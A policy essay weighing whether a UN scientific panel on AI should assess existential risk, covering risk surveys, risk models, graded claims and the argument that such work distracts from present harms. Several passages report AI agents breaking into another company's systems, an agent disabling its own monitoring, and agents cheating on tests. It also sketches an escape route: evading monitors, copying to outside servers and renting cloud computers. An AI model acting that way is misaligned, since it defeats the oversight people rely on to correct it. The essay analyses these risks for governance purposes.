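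Catastrophic and existential risks are also confused here. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* sets Hinton's figure beside a 10 percent estimate from more than 270 experts. But the experts were estimating the chance of an event within five years that kills more than a million people or causes over $100 billion in losses, so a large cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

The surveys show that concern about extinction extends beyond a few activists. But a government cannot learn from them whether the risk is 0.1 or 10 percent, and different readers would respond differently to the same number anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the risk at 15 percent and called herself an optimist.

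If a panel gives no estimate of the risk, officials will still find one in the newspapers. The panel could list the published estimates, explain who made them and how, and decline to endorse any of them. This would also reduce the influence of the panel's membership, because readers could see the whole range of estimates.

### Testing parts of a scenario

Researchers can test whether an AI system hides what it is doing, resists being shut down or copies itself to another computer, even though no experiment can show whether AI will end humanity. A loss of control would probably require several of these behaviours, so each result makes that scenario somewhat more or less plausible.

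Some of this behaviour has now occurred outside the laboratory, in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about it at the time, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Loss-of-control scenarios are therefore no longer entirely hypothetical.

The incidents leave a lot open:

- The agents' known aims had to do with the evaluation. Nobody has shown that they wanted to harm people or to survive.
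- People did stop them, so the incidents do not show that anyone lost control permanently.
- Nobody knows how common such behaviour is, because companies do not publish how many similar runs ended without trouble, and they may not have noticed or disclosed every failure.
- The incidents reveal nothing about permanent dictatorship or the gradual loss of human influence.

How much such incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person would have expected without them. Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 20 percent chance that current training methods regularly produce agents that knowingly work against their developers. If an incident is twice as likely when that is true as when it is false, the estimate should rise to 33 percent. If careless security makes the incident equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. The UN Panel offered both explanations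 in September, and a working group could look for evidence that distinguishes between the two, for instance by repeating the test with better security.

Better evidence would not remove all disagreement. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Other researchers who know about the same incidents still consider the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. But they would be disagreeing about what follows from observed behaviour, and a panel can describe that kind of disagreement much more usefully than one about intuitions.

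### Building a risk model

Engineers have long estimated the probability of accidents they have rarely or never seen. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to a study of nuclear reactors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its engineers started with an accident they wanted to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core, and worked backwards through the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could cause it. They then estimated how often each part fails and calculated the probability of the accident. But reviewers found that the study had understated its uncertainty, and the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

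An AI system has no fixed list of parts that can fail, and it can behave differently in different settings. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to find out what a risk model for AI would need. The workshop covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and some kinds of loss of control, but not permanent dictatorship or gradual disempowerment. Risk modelling for AI is at an early stage even for the subjects the workshop covered.

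One open problem is how the steps of a scenario depend on one another. Suppose an AI system can escape only if it evades monitoring, copies itself to outside servers and stays hidden there, and each step has a 10 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance of an escape is 0.1 percent. But a system that is good enough at computer security to do one of these may well be able to do all three, and the chance could then be as high as 10 percent, a hundred times greater. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. Modeling the connections is also laborious because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

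A model can also mislead when the probability of each step is very uncertain. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculated a risk of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but warned that averages are misleading when the inputs could differ by several orders of magnitude. If a scenario has three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 1 percent or 90 percent, the average probability of the whole scenario is 9.4 percent. Yet in seven cases out of eight the true figure is below 1 percent, and in the eighth it is 73 percent. A government that weighs expected damage would still use the 9.4 percent. But that single figure hides that the risk is probably either very small or very large, so research that showed which steps are likely would be more useful than a more precise average.

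The other problems from the workshop also bear on what a panel could claim:

- **Coverage.** Every model includes only some scenarios, so its total may be too low. This matters most for loss of control, where there are no past cases to suggest what is missing.
- **Change over time.** Attackers and defenders adapt, but most models describe a single moment.
- **Inputs.** Benchmarks measure whether an AI system can do something, not how likely anyone is to use it for harm. Experts have to fill the gap with their own estimates.
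- **Validation.** Nobody can check a model of a catastrophe against catastrophes, and the purpose of the model is to help prevent them.

The participants did not solve the problem of validation, but they suggested checking individual steps, for example with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Modellers can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the result changes much. If it does not, an error in that input matters less.

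The participants increasingly agreed that the field should build several models instead of looking for a single correct one. Two models' estimates of the expected damage might differ tenfold, but both could still show that better monitoring would reduce it more than stricter identity checks. Governments could use that ranking even if they trusted neither estimate. This approach would suit a scientific panel, which could compare independent teams' models, as the IPCC does with climate models. The participants also thought that modellers should update their work whenever the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates.

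### Three claims, graded

A panel could apply the IPCC's scales for evidence and agreement to claims of very different strength. These are illustrative grades, and an actual working group might choose others:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents sometimes violate instructions | Robust | High | Very high confidence |
| No reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous AI systems | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
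| AI will cause human extinction this century | Limited | Low | No confidence level and no probability |

The claim that AI agents sometimes violate instructions is easy to support. One well-documented case would be enough, and there are several kinds of evidence, including laboratory tests and incidents at more than one company. But the claim is not very informative. Officials would learn more from how often agents violate instructions during long tasks, and a panel could not give that figure without the companies' records.

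The claim about control, which is close to a sentence in the UN Panel's July report, is hard to grade. Because it is a negative claim, the evidence consists mainly of weaknesses in known methods, such as tests that some models can recognise. Experts also disagree about how far ordinary security and monitoring would go, and "reliable" is undefined and could mean one failure in a thousand or one in a billion. The group could make the narrower claim that no developer has publicly shown that its methods would keep control of systems much more capable than today's. This probably deserves high confidence, because one convincing demonstration would refute it. It also avoids suggesting that control is impossible.

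On extinction, the group should report limited evidence and low agreement, and nothing more. A survey with a median estimate of 10 percent would not improve either grade, because it adds no evidence about how extinction would happen and its answers range from 0 to 100 percent. The claim that AI will not cause extinction this century would get the same two grades, so officials should not take the grades as reassurance.

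The group could still assess a conditional claim about part of the route: if an AI system could copy itself to outside servers, pay for them and avoid detection, its developer alone could not shut it down. Security specialists can examine this claim without knowing how likely such a system is. The group could then report which of the conditions current systems meet. For example, if models became able to reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, the group could report this specific change to governments before anyone agreed on a probability of extinction.

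## The objection that the body would crowd out present harms

A government could believe that existential risk from AI is real and that scientists can assess parts of it, but still oppose a dedicated body because it worries that the body would take attention, seats, money or time away from work on the harms AI is already causing.

Critics usually say only that existential risk distracts from present harms. They could mean that the public might worry less about present harms, that governments might spend less time on them, that funders might pay for less research on them, or that the panel itself might give them fewer seats and less of its members' time. Each claim needs its own evidence, because people can worry about two dangers at once, but an hour that a panel member spends on one is not available for the other.

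### Who makes the objection

AI ethics researchers were among the first to object. In May 2023, soon after Hinton began warning publicly about advanced AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years. They point to the water that data centres use, and say that nobody knows the full environmental impact because the necessary data are not public. They argue that focusing on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects today.

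The journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial the following month. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial's two main complaints were that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes the editorial's closing lines, which contrast "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". A related reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

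The editorial's contrast between actual and hypothetical risks is partly out of date. AI agents breaking into another company's systems was hypothetical in 2023, but it happened in 2026. By the editorial's standard, loss of control is now arguably an actual risk, although extinction is as hypothetical as it was in 2023.

Governments that put development first have a different reason to object. The UN summary of the session that created the Panel describes the Panel's purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. A government that voted for the Panel on those terms could fairly complain if the Panel spent much of its time on extinction risk.

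The Panel's July report includes the kind of finding such a government might prefer. Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. When researchers tested machine translation into the language, "intravenous antibiotics" came out as "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox as syphilis. According to the United Nations report, such errors can be life-threatening. A health ministry that wants to use AI in its clinics needs to know about this now, and would probably get little practical use from a chapter on how AI systems might escape human control.

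### Does talk of extinction serve AI companies?

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenged the executives to shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

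None of them did so, which made critics suspect that the warnings were good for business. A product that sounds powerful enough to end the world may attract investors. Politicians may turn to the executives as the people who understand the danger. If politicians draft laws about future systems, companies may face less pressure over the ones they already sell. Swoboda and colleagues cite the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

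Swoboda and colleagues turn these suspicions into a formal "distraction argument" with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

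The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find that investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the concern about extinction. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, but there they usually played down their products' dangers. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed several on deepfakes and other present problems.

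Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one kind of risk can increase attention to others. They accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data could reduce discrimination but might do nothing about existential risk. Overall, they find the distraction argument largely unsupported.

This shows that the critics have not proved their case, which is less than showing that nobody was distracted. Some of the evidence has also aged. Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, exactly a year after his veto, although he signed another on companion chatbots two weeks later. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Swoboda and colleagues cite because it dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, lasted only until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order had also required companies to report safety tests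 of their most powerful models, so both causes lost at once. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.)

AI companies also disagree about how much attention future risks deserve. As Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg dismissed much of the talk about future AI as speculative and wanted to focus on current problems. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive and member of the UN Panel, as saying in September 2026 that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Warnings about extinction may help some companies, but others evidently see them as a threat.

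The charge of corporate interest still matters for how a dedicated body would work. People who have lost a job to a biased hiring program or appeared in a deepfake can talk to journalists and go to court, so evidence of present harms reaches the public in many ways. But when a model resists being shut down in a test, often only the company that ran the test has the evidence. A body on loss of control would therefore depend more on companies' goodwill than a group on child safety would, and companies would have more opportunities to influence its findings.

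### Public attention

The best evidence on whether warnings of extinction distract the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with participants in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as putting the sample at 10,800 people.

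The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and job losses, which still concerned them much more. Hoes called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she seems unlikely to have wanted to defend them.

Reading headlines in one session only weakly approximates three years of news coverage, and people might respond differently to repeated warnings. Still, Hoes and Gilardi found no drop in concern about present harms, whereas a simple version of the distraction argument predicts at least some.

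The experiments provide almost no evidence about a panel's budget, because concern, unlike a budget, has no fixed total. A participant can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias. But if the same person had to divide $100 between the two problems, every extra dollar for one would have to come from the other. A panel that allocates money or staff faces the same trade-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

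Newspapers are in between, because an article can cover many harms but has only one headline. The Reuters headline about catastrophic risks in the UN Panel's July report is only one case, but it suggests that a short chapter on extinction could dominate coverage of a long report mostly about other subjects.

The public may be less interested in existential risk than the editors are. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and conclude that concern about AI rises when messages focus on closer harms, such as unemployment, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, a body on existential risk would draw fairly little public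 attention away from present harms.

### Government agendas

Governments have much less time than the public does. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance lasted two days. If each of the UN's 193 member states spoke for four minutes, the speeches would take nearly 13 hours and fill both days. Any session on existential risk would therefore have to replace another session or run at the same time as one.

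Countries with large delegations could attend meetings on both existential risk and present harms. But a small country may have one official who covers AI, telecommunications and data protection, and that official would have to choose between them. Crowding out would therefore be a more serious problem for the countries that already have the least influence over AI.

Governments can avoid some of this competition by meeting separately. The twenty-two countries that adopted the declaration on human control of AI in September 2026 did so on the sidelines of the General Assembly, as dpa-AFX reported, so they did not need a place on its formal agenda. But they made up only 11 percent of the UN's members. Their declaration does not show that most countries want extreme risks to come first, though the other governments did not necessarily disagree with it.

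### Research money

A scientific panel can influence research funders, even though it awards no grants itself, by listing gaps in the evidence or by announcing a report that needs new studies, as the IPCC did with 1.5 °C of warming. A body on existential risk might have a similar effect on AI research, drawing some researchers away from other subjects.

Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that funders continued to support AI ethics organisations while concern about extinction grew. This rules out a collapse in funding, but it does not show what the organisations would have received if that concern had not grown. For example, an institute whose budget rose from $10 million to $12 million still lost $3 million if its budget would have risen to $15 million without competition from research on extinction.

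Supporters of a dedicated body reply that it could have separate funding. A philanthropist motivated by extinction risk might not have funded a study of biased hiring, so the body would take little money from existing work. This is a good answer about money, but specialists who can run long tests on AI agents are scarce, and a new donor cannot quickly produce more of them.

Separate funding could also make it harder to answer the charge of corporate interest. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reports that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Many of the wealthy people worried enough to fund a body on existential risk have made money from AI or are close to people who have. A grant from a government with no leading AI company would be less open to this charge.

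### The IPCC's special reports

The IPCC has had to decide how much extra work its authors and governments can manage. In 2016, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, governments agreed on three special reports for the sixth assessment cycle and an update of the methods for counting emissions. The special reports covered 1.5 °C of warming, land, and the oceans and frozen regions. Climate Analytics (2024) calls this a record number of special reports.

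For the IPCC's seventh cycle, governments agreed on only one special report, about cities, because they could not settle on proposals about system transitions, adaptation or tipping points. The IPCC also has to produce three working group reports, a synthesis report due by late 2029 and two reports on methods.

China was worried about the authors' workload, and governments also had a tight schedule to consider. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an account of their January 2024 meeting, describes a dispute over whether to finish the main reports by 2028, in time for the UN's second review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Most governments wanted to, but a few, mainly Saudi Arabia, China and India, blocked a decision, and the talks overran into a fifth day. Another special report would have made the 2028 deadline even harder to meet.

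The IPCC's decision shows that topics do compete inside a panel. But the loser was a possible report on extreme outcomes, and the report on cities was safe because governments had promised it eight years earlier. The IPCC then covered tipping points in a chapter of one of its main reports, which required no extra volume. This is a reason for the UN Panel to prefer a chapter to a separate body if time is short.

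An IPCC special report does not necessarily take authors away from the main assessment, because the IPCC recruits new authors for every report. The one on 1.5 °C had 91 authors and review editors from 40 countries. The reports compete mainly for the time of reviewers, support staff and government delegates. The UN Panel cannot recruit in this way because the General Assembly fixed its size at 40, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* gives the end of the present members' term as 11 February 2029.

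### Dividing 40 members

If the UN Panel spread its 40 members evenly over its seven domains, each domain would have 5.7 members. The table shows what would be left if members of a new group did nothing else:

| Members in the new group | Share of the Panel | Members left per domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 10% | 5.1 |
| 6 | 15% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25% | 4.3 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 3.6 |
| 20 | 50% | 2.9 |

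A group of six would therefore take slightly less than one member from each domain. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends groups of 15 to 20, and one group of that size would take up to half the Panel. The Oxford plan avoids this by bringing in separate experts for its four groups, 60 to 80 people in total.

Members of the new group would probably not give up all their other work. Suppose the Panel's 40 members each have 20 hours a month for Panel work, or 800 hours in total. If six of them spent half their time on existential risk, that would take 60 hours, or 7.5 percent of the total. The new group would also reduce the time for other subjects in shared meetings. If a three-day plenary had 18 working hours divided equally among subjects, adding an eighth subject would cut the time for each from about 2 hours and 34 minutes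 to 2 hours and 15 minutes.

These averages don't show which experts would move. Sonia Livingstone, a member from Britain who studies children's lives online, is unlikely to leave work on child safety to work on loss of control. The new group would take mostly technical experts from the domain on security, systems and environmental implications, which already covers loss of control. That domain also covers the environment, so work on the environment might suffer most. But if the new group took over loss of control completely, the domain's remaining authors would have one less subject to cover and might have more time for the environment than before.

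Support staff could limit the Panel's work more than the number of seats does. The Panel's July report lists only three people from the United Nations University under editing and drafting support. Another chapter would add to their work, and an urgent brief after an incident could take them away from everything else.

The Panel has already had to choose once, when it wrote its first brief about the Hugging Face break-in instead of a planned subject such as the environment. The July report gave no dates for the planned briefs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one delayed them, but the members who wrote it must have taken time from other work. A dedicated group could have handled the incident while others worked on the environment. This is the best argument that a separate group could protect work on present harms, but it holds only if the group has its own staff.

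### Common causes and remedies

Some critics and supporters of work on existential risk agree that present harms and existential risk overlap. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan wrote in 2023 that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* adds that the harms of existing systems may make other existential risks worse. For example, a society would find it harder to respond to a pandemic if people no longer trusted any source of information.

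The causes can also be similar. A chatbot trained to keep users engaged may end up agreeing with a user's delusions, and an agent trained to score well on a test may end up cheating on it. In both cases, the company training the system rewarded something slightly different from what it wanted. A research group that learned how to detect this in chatbots might also learn something about agents.

Qinghua Lu, an engineer on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in the Panel's release for the September brief that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity rely on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. A single reporting system could record both a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager and an agent that disabled its own monitoring. Lu also warns that the practices of those industries may not be enough for more capable agents, so a remedy that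 works for present harms may fail in the extreme case.

Remedies for extreme risks and present harms sometimes conflict. According to the United Nations report, developers in poorer countries have adapted openly released models for uses such as predicting crop yields and reading medical images. But nobody can take back a released model, even if it turns out to help people write malicious software. A rule against releasing the most capable models could therefore reduce an extreme risk but deprive a hospital of a tool it could afford. A dedicated body would assess the risk that such a rule addresses, though it could not recommend the rule. If its members all specialized in loss of control, they might overlook the hospital, so the body would need at least one member who works on access to AI.

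### A group with an end date

A time-limited mandate could reassure governments that fear a permanent shift in priorities. If the Panel created a group in late 2026 for two annual reports, the group would finish in 2028, before the present members' term ends. The members could then compare its work with that of the other domains and decide whether to continue the group.

The two-year limit would make the group less useful, however. The group might have time to agree on definitions and build the first models of how control could fail, but those models would soon go out of date if nobody maintained them. The Panel could reduce this problem by publishing the group's data and methods so that another team could continue the work.

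### When present harms crowd out extreme ones

Present harms can also crowd out existential risk. People who suffer from present harms can vote, sue companies and speak to journalists, while most potential victims of a future catastrophe do not know they are at risk. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that politicians pay attention to present problems because of elections, and that companies do so to protect their brands. The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were also more worried about present harms than about existential risk.

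The UN Panel's plans in July followed this pattern, but the Hugging Face break-in then led the Panel to put loss of control first. The Panel seems to respond to events and political demand more than to any fixed preference for addressing present or future harms.

If so, the subjects most likely to lose out are those that never produce a dramatic event, whether present harms or existential risks. A mistranslated prescription in Tigrinya affects one patient at a time, and humans might lose influence so gradually that no one could name the day it happened.
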